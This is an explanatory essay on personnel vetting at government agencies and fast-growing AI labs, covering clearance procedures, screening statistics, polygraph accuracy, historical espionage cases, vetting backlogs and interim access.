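# Vetting staff and outside evaluators when safety-critical organisations and AI labs grow fast

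## What vetting is for, and why growth strains it

Vetting is the checking of a person, before and during employment, to decide whether to trust them with a role or with access. A government agency or an AI company may have to fill several hundred sensitive posts in one year, with only a few people who can check and train the recruits. An organisation that staffs this work for a normal year's hiring will run short in a year of rapid growth. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a current case. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint in October 2026, describes leading firms that had quickly added thousands of employees. In it, Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, asked whether the firms' ability to manage those risks was keeping pace. Nahum has a product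 to sell, but any employer growing that fast should be able to answer his question.

Governments have written more about vetting than anyone else. The US government's guide *Personnel Vetting Basics* describes it as a set of rules, processes and tools for making and maintaining a "trust determination". Agencies first estimate how much damage the holder of a post could do, then set the depth of the checks accordingly. One scale rates the potential harm to the public's trust in government, from low to high risk. Another, for posts that touch national security, runs from "significant or serious" damage to "inestimable" damage. The same approach covers soldiers, civil servants and private contractors, according to the government's page on *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, its programme for reforming the system.

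Safety-critical roles, those in which one person's error, negligence or malice could cause severe harm, are at the upper end. On British railways, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* define driving, signalling and coupling vehicles as safety-critical tasks where they could significantly affect people's health or safety, along with practical training in those tasks. Maintenance counts too, unless a safety-critical worker or a controller of such work supervises and checks it. At an AI lab, any post whose holder can copy the model weights is an obvious candidate, because the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and whoever copies them has the model.

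An insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors and visiting evaluators, who could misuse it. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also includes people who used to have access and people who merely know how the organisation works. Insiders can do harm without meaning to. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from those who make honest mistakes and those who act for gain or out of a grudge. Britain's National Protective Security Authority adds in *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* that a deliberate act requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Vetting bears mostly on motivation, because capability is usually the reason for hiring the person and opportunity comes with the job.

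### Four questions in one word

When people call a recruit "vetted", they may mean that the person is competent, that they are honest and reliable, that no foreign state or criminal has a hold on them, or that they have no conflict of interest. Four invented recruits to an AI lab show how someone can meet some of these standards but not others.

Anna has a spotless record, no debts and no outside ties, but she has never run a large computer network, and in her first month she leaves the model weights open to the whole company. Ben is an excellent engineer with no compromising contacts and no conflicting interests, but he signs off safety tests that he has not run. Carla is able and truthful and has no stake in the outcome of her work, but a foreign security service has let her know that it knows where her parents live. David is skilled and scrupulous, and nobody could blackmail him, but his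 job is to judge whether a model is safe to release, and his wife owns shares whose price depends on his answer.

A government clearance would deal unevenly with these four. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) contains the thirteen guidelines, A to M, that officials across the US executive branch use to decide cases. Ben's habits fall under "personal conduct", which covers dishonesty, rule-breaking and false statements on security forms. Carla's trouble falls under "foreign influence", which can apply even if she has done nothing wrong, because a relative abroad is enough if the tie increases the risk of coercion. Debt and unexplained wealth matter for a similar reason. Someone who is financially overextended, for example, has more reason to look for illicit money.

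David might well get a clearance. The guideline on "outside activities" covers conflicts of interest only when they conflict with a person's duty to protect information, as a second job with a foreign organisation might. Its listed conditions do not include owning shares in an American company that one has to assess. Anna would pass easily, since none of the thirteen guidelines covers whether a person can do the job. The railway rules have the opposite gap, because an assessor judges competence and physical and mental fitness but the regulations do not cover debts or loyalties. An employer who takes a clearance as general proof of suitability has left at least one of the four questions unasked, and probably two.

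The questions are also worth keeping apart because they have different remedies. Training and a good supervisor can make Anna safe. David's wife can sell, or somebody else can make the judgement. Carla can report the approach promptly, which American adjudicators count in her favour, and her employer can keep her away from whatever the foreign service wants. Less can be done for Ben. The mitigating factors in the guidelines include that a lapse was old or minor, or that he put it right before anyone confronted him.

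### From application to access

Vetting starts with checks of identity and records. In Britain the employer does these checks, even when the employer is a government department. *National security vetting*, the government's guide to clearance levels, lists four baseline checks: identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, which a person must still declare. Passing them does not give a person clearance, though the higher levels build on them. In the United States the candidate first receives a conditional offer, then gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign travel and close associates.

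A private company can do much of this through its own personnel staff. NPSA's *Employment Screening* adds qualifications, finances and time spent overseas to the baseline list. NPSA's *Employment Screening Quick Guide* advises employers to get references from former employers and from schools or universities, including an assessment of the person if possible. American companies can search court and police records, but CISA's *Resources for Onboarding and Employment Screening* (2024) warns that some records require the applicant's written consent and some are released only to the applicant. The job interview is another check the company can do itself. In both settings the hiring manager conducts it, and it is usually the only test of competence.

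Investigation comes next, and governments and companies handle it differently. In government vetting, trained investigators verify the questionnaire, may interview the candidate and people who know them well, and report the results. The largest provider of these investigations in the United States is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and in Britain it is United Kingdom Security Vetting. In Britain, the depth of the investigation depends on the level of clearance. For a Security Check, which gives long-term access to SECRET material, officials look at spent and unspent convictions, credit history and the files of the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, but interview the candidate only in exceptional cases. For Developed Vetting, which gives frequent access to TOP SECRET material, an investigating officer interviews the candidate in detail, speaks to referees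 and reviews the household's finances, including those of a spouse or partner.

A company cannot ordinarily check applicants against intelligence files. In Britain, the government department responsible for a post decides whether it requires security clearance, and a purely commercial post has no such department. The company can pay for a more thorough search of public records and call more referees, but these checks will find nothing against an applicant known only to an intelligence service.

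Adjudication is the decision to grant or refuse trust, based on the evidence an investigation gathered. In the American system, an adjudicator who took no part in the investigation makes this decision by weighing the good and the bad, an approach the Security Executive Agent calls the "whole-person concept". An old offence counts for less than a recent one, and the adjudicator considers the person's age at the time, their motive and the chance of a repeat. Any doubt counts against the applicant, which means accepting that some harmless people will be refused. Successful applicants receive a security clearance, which is a government's formal finding that a person may receive classified or otherwise protected information. In a company, the decision often rests with personnel staff, a security team or the hiring manager, even though the hiring manager is the person who most wants the post filled.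 Unless the company has set up a separate decision-maker, it has no equivalent of the adjudicator.

American agencies distinguish eligibility from access. A favourable decision makes an employee eligible, but the employee sees classified material only once the agency decides that the work requires it. A company takes the same step when a manager approves an account or a key card, though nothing obliges the company to grant access sparingly. Agencies may also let a recruit start on a preliminary determination while the full investigation continues. This is one form of interim access, meaning access granted before vetting is complete.

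Staff also need review after they join, because people change. NPSA reports that in almost all the insider events its researchers studied, the person was under professional, personal or financial stress, and that colleagues could usually have seen worrying behaviour beforehand. American agencies now enrol most posts in continuous vetting, which means repeated or automated checks on people already admitted. British rules require a formal review of most Security Check clearances after ten years and of Developed Vetting after seven, and the official responsible for the risk may shorten those periods for staff with weaker day-to-day oversight. In a company, line managers and the security team, if there is one, are responsible for this review. They also have to deal with departures. CISA added advice on staff who leave on bad terms when it revised its guide for such teams in September 2026, according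 to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

### How growth defeats the process

A hiring surge is recruitment so fast that it exceeds an organisation's normal capacity to check, train or supervise people. Vetting can then fail in three ways: the checks fall behind, the organisation lowers or waives its standard, or it can no longer supervise the people it has admitted.

A vetting office falls behind when files arrive faster than it can finish them. If it can finish 40 files a month and a recruitment drive sends it 60, after a year 240 files are waiting and a new applicant faces a six-month delay, even though the office has not slowed down. The American government's backlog of clearance cases peaked at 725,000 before dropping to near 200,000 by February 2020, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Such a queue is hard to escape because one agency, the Defense Counterintelligence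 and Security Agency (DCSA), is responsible for 85% of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Hiring more investigators helps only after a delay, because the organisation must check and train them too.

The American rules name several ways to make an open exception to a vetting standard. An adjudicator grants a "waiver" when serious adverse information would normally bar the person but the benefit clearly outweighs the concern, and a "condition" when a remaining problem requires extra monitoring or restricted access. A "deviation" admits someone despite a gap in the investigation, such as a missing interview or six months of the past five years that nobody looked into. Agencies must record each exception, so somebody can count them later. Standards can also fall without any record, as when nobody rings a referee or a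 hiring panel starts to pass candidates it would have rejected a year earlier.

Competition adds to the temptation to skip checks, because each one takes time. After prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room, people familiar with the company told reporters that staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders since before late 2022. According to these people, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, some of those staff had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. The complaints were more about how the company handled information than how it hired, and most of the people who made them were anonymous, but a manager with posts to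 fill faces the same trade-off between speed and care.

The loss of supervision is harder to see, because it can happen even when every file is complete. Ten experienced people can supervise twenty recruits by taking two each, but if a hundred arrive, each has ten. The railway regulations let a trainee do safety-critical work without having passed an assessment, which makes sense only while somebody competent is teaching. They also let a fitter's work fall outside the definition of safety-critical work, but only while a person assessed as competent in that same task checks it. When supervisors have too many recruits to watch properly, more jobs become safety-critical just as fewer people can judge whether the newcomers do them well. Vetting cannot make up for this, because Anna's mistake and Carla's phone call from abroad both happen after they are admitted.

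Outside evaluators, who test a lab's models for dangerous abilities, need deep access, especially when they are embedded inside the lab. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a test for chemical or biological weapons knowledge can release controlled information to whoever runs it. The lab therefore has good reason to vet evaluators as closely as its own staff. But if the lab alone decides whom to admit, it can pick the evaluators who are friendliest to it.

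## What a screening process can and cannot detect

A vetting office with no backlog and no waivers will still make mistakes. The number depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of people screened who actually pose the risk. A false positive is a harmless person whom the screen flags, and a false negative is a risky person who passes. The selection ratio is the share of applicants an employer hires, and it rises when the number of jobs grows faster than the number of applicants. An employer can use these four quantities to estimate how well a screen will work and how rapid hiring changes the result.

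### Rare risks and false alarms

Suppose an organisation screens 5,000 people, of whom five (1 in 1,000) are serious risks, with a strict test that catches 80% of risky people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test catches four of the five, and one gets in. It also flags about 250 of the 4,995 harmless people, so only 4 of the roughly 254 people flagged, or 1.6%, are serious risks.

Now suppose the organisation uses a lenient test, which catches 50% of risky people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The number of harmless people flagged drops by 200, to about 50, but on average 2.5 of the five risky people get in, one or two more than before. Whether the lenient test is better depends on how much harm one risky person could do and how easily the organisation can replace the applicants it turns away.

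The chance that a flagged person is a real risk follows from Bayes' theorem:

bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of risky people the test catches, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. When b is tiny, even a small f produces far more false alarms than catches.

An office can treat each flag as a reason to investigate, but at 40 files a month it would need more than six months to work through 254 of them. A second test would reduce the number faster. If it had the same error rates as the strict test, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut the 250 false alarms to about 12, but it would also clear roughly one of the four people correctly flagged. In practice the errors will often coincide, because an honest applicant who gets nervous in one interview will probably get nervous in the next.

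Nobody knows the true base rate for serious betrayal, but it is probably well below 1 in 1,000. Taylor and Snow (2010) put the share of people with classified access who ever commit treason at less than 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate the strict test would flag some 6,250 harmless people for every traitor it caught. Some spies escape notice, but the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that the base rate would be very low even if there were ten times as many major threats as the press had reported.

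Screening works better for lesser faults because they are more common. The committee thought that telling secrets to unauthorised people, including "pillow talk", was probably far more frequent than espionage. If one applicant in ten had invented a qualification, a check with the strict test's error rates would be correct for about 64% of the people it flagged. An employer therefore has good reason to ring the university, even if it can't detect spies.

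### What the polygraph can do

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was higher than it expected any polygraph to achieve in practice. The table compares the committee's results with those of the invented tests above.

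| Screen | Risky people caught | Risky people missed | Harmless people flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, 5,000 people (illustrative) | 4 | 1 | 250 | 62 |
| Lenient test, 5,000 people (illustrative) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 people | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms, 10,000 people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

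An agency using the polygraph in the last row could truthfully claim that it classified more than 99.5% of its staff correctly, even though it passed eight of its ten spies.

Polygraphs are likely to be less accurate in real screening than in studies. All 57 studies the committee used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four of them went on to imitate screening. A volunteer who has just pretended to steal something knows exactly what the lie is and has little to lose, whereas an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know the right answer. Spies also have a reason to learn countermeasures, which alter the bodily responses the machine records.

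Police experience with the polygraph is a poor guide to staff screening because suspects are much more likely to be guilty than the people an organisation screens. The committee considered a somewhat less accurate test, set to catch half of all liars. If half the people tested are lying, 81% of those who fail are liars, but if only 1 in 1,000 is lying, the share falls to 0.4%.

Agencies have had trouble with both false positives and false negatives. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some were in effect suspended for years. The Defense Department seems to have erred toward false negatives. In the 8,784 counterintelligence examinations it reported, only 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance, and the committee inferred that most major threats would pass such a screen. It also judged that testing the FBI's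 Robert Hanssen three times during his 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

The committee worried most about how officials interpreted a pass. It found a widespread belief in several agencies that someone who passed was "cleared" of suspicion. A pass on the polygraph in the last row of the table lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. An agency that relaxed its other precautions because of a pass would be less safe than if it had never used the polygraph.

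The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. No alternative had yet outperformed the polygraph, it added, and the same arithmetic would apply to any method of similar accuracy. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had prompted much of the debate, cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but an honest person who takes the test is still as likely to fail it.

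### More hires at the same standard

Growth raises the danger even if an organisation never touches its standard. With the strict test and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that any one person is both risky and missed is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Among n people, the chance that at least one risky person passes is:

1 − [1 − b(1 − s)]ⁿ

This comes to about 18% for 1,000 people and 63% for 5,000. With the lenient test, the figures are 39% and 92%. To screen 5,000 people and keep the risk at 18%, an organisation would need a test that caught 96% of risky people, and the polygraph evidence suggests it is unlikely to find one.

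Each new hire poses no more risk than earlier hires did. For petty theft, the risk per person is what matters, because a company five times the size can absorb five times the losses. But where one person can do irreversible harm, the number of people matters too. If any one of several hundred engineers could copy a lab's model weights, the lab has to consider the chance that at least one of them would.

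The formula assumes that everyone has the same small chance of being a risk and that the test's mistakes are independent. A hostile intelligence service could violate both assumptions by sending several applicants to a large public recruitment drive and coaching them all in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Agencies Fear Some Applicants Are Terrorists* reported that American intelligence officials worried about this when the National Security Agency was planning to hire 7,500 people in five years. If such a drive doubled the base rate to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one miss among 5,000 people would rise from 63% to 86%.

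### Fewer applicants for each job

Growth also lowers the average competence of new hires if the employer has to take a larger share of applicants (a higher selection ratio). Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and the employer ranks them by a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The top 100 will perform, on average, 0.70 standard deviations above the applicant mean, which is better than about three-quarters of applicants. If the employer has to fill 500 jobs from the same 1,000 applicants, it must hire the top half, and the average falls to 0.32 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 63% of applicants.

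The formula for the average is:

r × φ(z) ÷ p

Here r is the correlation, p is the selection ratio, z is the cut-off score in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that score. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average is 0.4 × 0.1755 ÷ 0.10. For the top half, z is 0 and φ(z) is 0.399. The calculation assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed and linearly related, that the employer hires strictly from the top of the list, and that everyone accepts. Real employers will usually do worse, because the best candidates have other offers.

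The average does not show how many hires a supervisor has to worry about. On the same assumptions, about 23 of the 100 hires would perform worse than the average applicant, compared with about 185 of the 500. No plausible improvement in the method would make up for hiring 500 people instead of 100, since the employer would need a correlation of 0.88 to bring the average back to 0.70.

Researchers disagree about how well real screening methods predict job performance, because they can usually measure the performance only of people an employer has hired. If the employer used the test being studied to choose them, the low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust their estimates upwards to correct for it.

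Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had overcorrected for the narrower range of scores among people already hired. Their argument rested on concurrent studies, which test people already doing the job. An employer may have chosen those people by some other means, so their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. For such studies, they recommended no correction without credible evidence of how much the range had narrowed. They concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way, may have overtaken tests of cognitive ability as the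 best single predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the professional society SIOP.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the revision's reasoning for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Other critics object that the new estimates do not account for job complexity, and think it is too early to rank ability tests lower.

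For an employer in a hiring surge, the selection ratio, or the share of applicants hired, matters more than this dispute among psychologists. If a method's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with job performance, hiring the top tenth of applicants yields recruits who perform on average 0.53 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With a much better method, whose correlation is 0.5, hiring the top half yields a gain of only 0.40. The dispute is also only about predicting job performance. A structured interview might well have shown that Anna, the recruit who left the model weights open to the whole company, had never run a large network, but it would have had little chance of revealing that a foreign service was about to threaten Carla's parents.

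### When insiders turn

Screening applicants can detect bad intentions only in those who already have them. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 American spies for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, which has collected public information on such cases for decades. They concluded that "very few" people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. Most decide later, when need, opportunity and circumstances combine.

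Interviews with spies support this. In Project Slammer, American agencies spent hours interviewing thirty espionage offenders and giving them psychological tests. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that none had entered a position of trust intending to spy. The sample included only offenders who agreed to talk, and prisoners may prefer to describe a betrayal as a lapse rather than a plan. Still, the two kinds of evidence agree, and Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also treats employees who turn after joining as the more common case.

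Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop when his marriage failed and his debts grew. He feared that an approaching routine reinvestigation would uncover the debts and cost him his clearance and his job. In 1984 he offered to sell secrets about stealth technology to the Soviet Union, but the FBI intercepted him. Screening at the time of his hiring could not have detected the debts because he did not yet have them.

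Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of their 150 spies, or 27%, had gone through a divorce, a death in the family or a similar upheaval in the months before they began spying. They were cautious about what this proved, since most people have ups and downs in any eight-month period. About 80% of the spies had shown at least one sign that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern: 44% had foreign attachments, 39% had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27% used illegal drugs. But plenty of loyal employees have debts and foreign relatives too. If 20% of loyal staff showed some such sign (an invented figure), an employer who screened 5,000 people, five of them risky, would flag about 1,000, including four of the five.

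*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) later extended the study to 209 offenders, 62 of whom held no clearance when they began. The share without clearance rose from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began in 1990 or later. Some had never had access and worked through somebody who did, while others relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. A clearance check on the offender would therefore not have helped in many of these cases. Offenders also became older. Half of those who began in 1990 or later were at least 40, an age at which an entry check may be many years out of date.

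A few people did set out to deceive from the beginning, and they did great damage. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student, in 1983, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraph tests, and then returned to careers in government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and passed secrets to Havana for 17 years. A Cuban official also recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to classified information. He found one at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for three decades.

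Vetting after entry also has a mixed record. At least six of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied went through a security review while they were spying and kept their clearances. Continuous vetting is partly meant to detect such people sooner.

### Whether entry checks are worth the trouble

A sceptic could conclude from these findings that vetting is useless, because the tests are too inaccurate to find rare offenders, the signs they look for are common among innocent people, and most offenders have nothing to hide when they apply. On this view, an organisation should hire without vetting and spend the money on monitoring its staff.

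This argument rests on studies of people who committed espionage, which leave out everyone whom vetting turned away. Few of the spies joined with a plan to spy. That may be because hardly anybody has such a plan, or because people who had one were rejected or never applied, expecting to fail the checks. The data cannot separate these explanations. To do so, an agency would have to admit some people unchecked and see what happened, which no agency is likely to try.

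Deterrence is a serious argument for polygraph screening, although the evidence for it is thin. The National Research Council committee thought it likely that polygraph tests put off some poor security risks from applying, discouraged some violations and prompted people to admit others, but it was struck by how little research there was on these effects. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, so even an inaccurate test may deter. An employer who relies on this has to be careful not to start believing that an inaccurate test is accurate. Screening also deters some people the employer wants, since an honest physicist may take a job elsewhere rather than risk a false accusation.

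The case for entry checks is stronger when the warning signs are plain, because acting on them doesn't require subtle predictions. John Walker had convictions for burglary as a teenager, when courts often let delinquents choose the Navy over jail. The Navy took him and gave him a clearance, and he sold its codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. A rule excluding people with his record would have kept him out. It would also have excluded many reformed teenagers, but that may be acceptable for a post with access to codes. Forged qualifications and recent serious crimes are just as easy to act on once somebody has checked for them. PERSEREC's researchers never proposed abandoning entry checks, and Herbig and Wiskoff called them necessary, particularly for young military recruits.

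Entry checks also give supervisors a baseline. If an employer knows what someone earned and owed on joining, sudden wealth or debt stands out. In the 2002 study, 27 of the 150 spies had visibly spent more than their known income could explain. A recorded tie to a foreign country can help a manager decide which projects to keep someone off.

The evidence supports shifting effort from screening newcomers to checking existing staff. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, found that the security system spent most heavily on screening newcomers, while the greater risk came from people who had held positions of trust for years. PERSEREC's next study repeated this criticism ten years later. But spending more on checks of existing staff is wasted if nobody acts on the results. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors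 that he no longer wanted his job and asked them to take away his clearance. He was hard to replace, so they recommended counselling and left the clearance in place, and he went on to pass secrets to East Germany for six years.

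## Backlogs, interim access and checks done badly under pressure

A backlog of vetting files outlasts the hiring surge that caused it. An office that finishes 100 files a week but receives 120 has 520 waiting after 26 weeks, and a new file waits more than five weeks before anyone opens it. If arrivals then drop to 90 a week, the backlog shrinks by only ten files a week and takes another year to clear.

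### Why delays grow before an office is full

Files wait even when an office has enough capacity on average, because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. An investigator with a quiet week cannot save the spare time for a busy one. In the simplest model of a queue, one investigator takes files in order, and both the arrivals and the working times vary at random. The average time from a file's arrival to its completion is then:

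1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose an investigator can finish one file a week. If files arrive at 80% of that rate, each takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 weeks, from arrival to completion. At 95% it takes 20 weeks, so about a fifth more work quadruples the delay. At 99% it takes 100 weeks. Waits are shorter in a large office where whoever is free picks up the next file, but they still rise steeply as the office nears its limit. The formula holds only while arrivals stay below capacity. Above that, the queue keeps growing, as in the example of the 520 files.

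If investigators are idle for a fifth of the week, cutting staff to remove that slack saves a little money in a normal year but leaves no spare capacity for a surge. A manager who sees the idle time may still conclude that the office is overstaffed.

Hiring more investigators makes the delay worse at first. Officials at the National Background Investigations Bureau, which ran most American investigations before DCSA took over, explained that experienced investigators did less casework because they had to train the new ones. Their account appears in an online discussion, *The Security Clearance Applicant Loses in the DSS vs. NBIB Debate*. So many investigators left that the bureau planned for 277 full-time vacancies at any given time.

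Suppose the office that finishes 100 files a week has 50 investigators and hires ten more. If each recruit takes up half of an experienced colleague's time for six months and finishes no files during that period, output falls to 90 a week. After 26 weeks the queue is 780 files, compared with 520 without the new hires. From then on, the 60 investigators can finish 120 files a week, which is just enough to stop the queue from growing.

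### Waiting or starting early

Managers with a backlog can make applicants wait, let them start before the checks are finished, pay contractors to investigate, or shorten the investigation. Waiting keeps the checks intact but leaves posts empty. It also drives some candidates away, probably starting with those who have other offers. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the senior officials who oversee American vetting reform, acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the process.

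American agencies usually deal with vetting delays by granting interim access. About 80% of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had supplied data. An agency first checks the applicant's forms, fingerprints and the records most likely to reveal problems. For high-risk posts, this took 24 days on average in April to June 2026. The full process took 148 days in the previous quarter, so a recruit might work for about four months before the final decision.

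A backlog increases the number of these half-checked staff even if hiring stays the same. If an organisation takes on ten people a week and each works on interim access for 18 weeks, it has 180 people on interim access at any time. If the wait doubles to 36 weeks, it has 360. The final decision also becomes harder to make impartially, because refusing someone who already does the job means finding a replacement.

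Interim access is most dangerous when the full investigation never starts. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for White House staff for up to six months. Natalie Harp, one of his closest aides, may have received it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites an MS Now report that she worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process and declined several times to begin it. She has since submitted the forms and received a clearance. The article's author, a former intelligence official, accepts that a new administration cannot leave important posts empty for six months, but objects to leaving a risk unexamined.

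People can also get early access without anyone deciding to accept the risk. A 2026 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that airport workers had received security badges before their background checks were complete, and that some checks had used inaccurate identity information, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*. Employers can guard against unapproved early access by setting badges and accounts to expire on a fixed date unless someone records that the check is finished.

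### Outsourcing and the USIS case

Demand for American security clearances rose after the attacks of September 2001, as agencies and their contractors took on more secret work. In 2004 Congress set a target of deciding at least 90% of applications within an average of 60 days, with 40 for the investigation and 20 for adjudication. A year later, auditors found a "significant shortage" of trained investigators in government and private firms, according to the trade outlet Federal News Network. The Defense Department had hired more adjudicators and paid them overtime, but they could not decide cases until investigators had finished their work.

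Contractors did much of the investigating. The largest, US Investigations Services (USIS), was privatised in 1996 and had worked since then for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. It handled about 65% of the contractors' workload, according to *Personnel Security Clearance Reform*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The contract required USIS to review the quality of every investigation before sending it in.

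The Justice Department alleged that from at least March 2008 until at least September 2012, USIS sent OPM cases as complete when some of the reports in them had not had that review. USIS employees called this "dumping" or "flushing". According to the government's complaint, it happened in about 665,000 investigations, some 40% of the company's total for the period. The department alleged that USIS did this for money, and that OPM made payments and added contract incentives it would have withheld had it known. USIS, OPM's largest supplier, also had a separate contract to help with OPM's quality control by carrying out final reviews before cases went to the agencies that had requested them.

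Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, exposed the practice by suing under the False Claims Act, which allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf. The government then took up the case. OPM let the contract lapse in September 2014, and USIS and its parent company, Altegrity, filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. They settled that August by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. No court ruled on whether USIS was liable, so the account remains an allegation.

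It is hard to tell how much the missing reviews mattered. OPM examined USIS cases in June 2015 and found that those USIS had not reviewed were generally less complex, and that OPM's own reviewers had sent back a smaller share of them. USIS may have skipped the files least likely to contain mistakes. But the lower rate does not prove that the reviews were unnecessary, because reviewers would send back easy files less often anyway, and a review is also meant to catch the occasional file that only looks easy.

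The Washington Times (2015) noted that USIS had screened both Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, and Aaron Alexis, who held a clearance when he killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard that September. The official record does not support blaming dumping for both cases. The company had investigated Alexis in 2007, before the alleged dumping began, and OPM said after the shooting that the file met its standards. Federal counterintelligence officials found the company's 2011 reinvestigation of Snowden incomplete, but Raymond reported for Reuters that the lawsuit was separate from the questions about that review. The Justice Department's announcement of the settlement mentions neither man.

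If OPM was right about Alexis, his case suggests a problem with the standards themselves. An investigator can follow every rule and still pass someone dangerous, and a quality review that only checks the file against the rules will not catch the mistake.

### From 190,000 cases to 725,000

Dropping USIS removed a large part of the government's capacity for investigations. If contractors then did about 60% of investigations, as they did in 2017, USIS had handled roughly 40% of the total. The backlog grew from 190,700 cases in August 2014, a month before the contract lapsed, to 581,200 by April 2017 and 710,800 by February 2018, according to *Personnel Security Clearances*, Farrell's 2018 Senate testimony for GAO. The loss of USIS was probably not the only cause, because investigation standards had also become more demanding and the bureau kept losing investigators.

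The official goal was 180,000 cases rather than zero, because even an office with no delays has files in progress. NBIB (2018), the investigations bureau, made the same point when it warned against calling its whole inventory a backlog. But in fiscal year 2016, investigating an initial Secret clearance took a quarterly average of 92 to 135 days, against a target of 40, and these averages left out the slowest 10% of cases. The share of agencies that missed their targets for such clearances in at least three of the year's four quarters rose from 73% in 2012 to 98% in 2016.

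By December 2017 the government had approved seventeen measures in response, including guidance on interim access, more interviews by video, and references taken by telephone, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). New instructions in June 2018 changed parts of the investigation. Within three months the inventory fell from its peak of 725,000 to 657,000, which a White House report credited to "risk-based modifications", as HSToday reported.

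New investigators could not have done much in three months, so most of that first drop probably came from doing less work on each case. The later decline, to 424,000 in 2019, came more from new technology and recruitment, according to Federal News Network. Some of the dropped work may have been pointless, but only a comparison of old and new investigations of similar people could show how much useful information was lost.

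### Trusted Workforce 2.0 and the latest times

Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform programme that began in 2018, was meant to change how vetting works as well as shrink the backlog. It reduces five levels of investigation to three and replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Much of this depends on a new computer system, which the Defense Department expected to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for GAO, reports that the department now expects to complete it in fiscal year 2027. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by 2024 and planned to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Officials have postponed the end of the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

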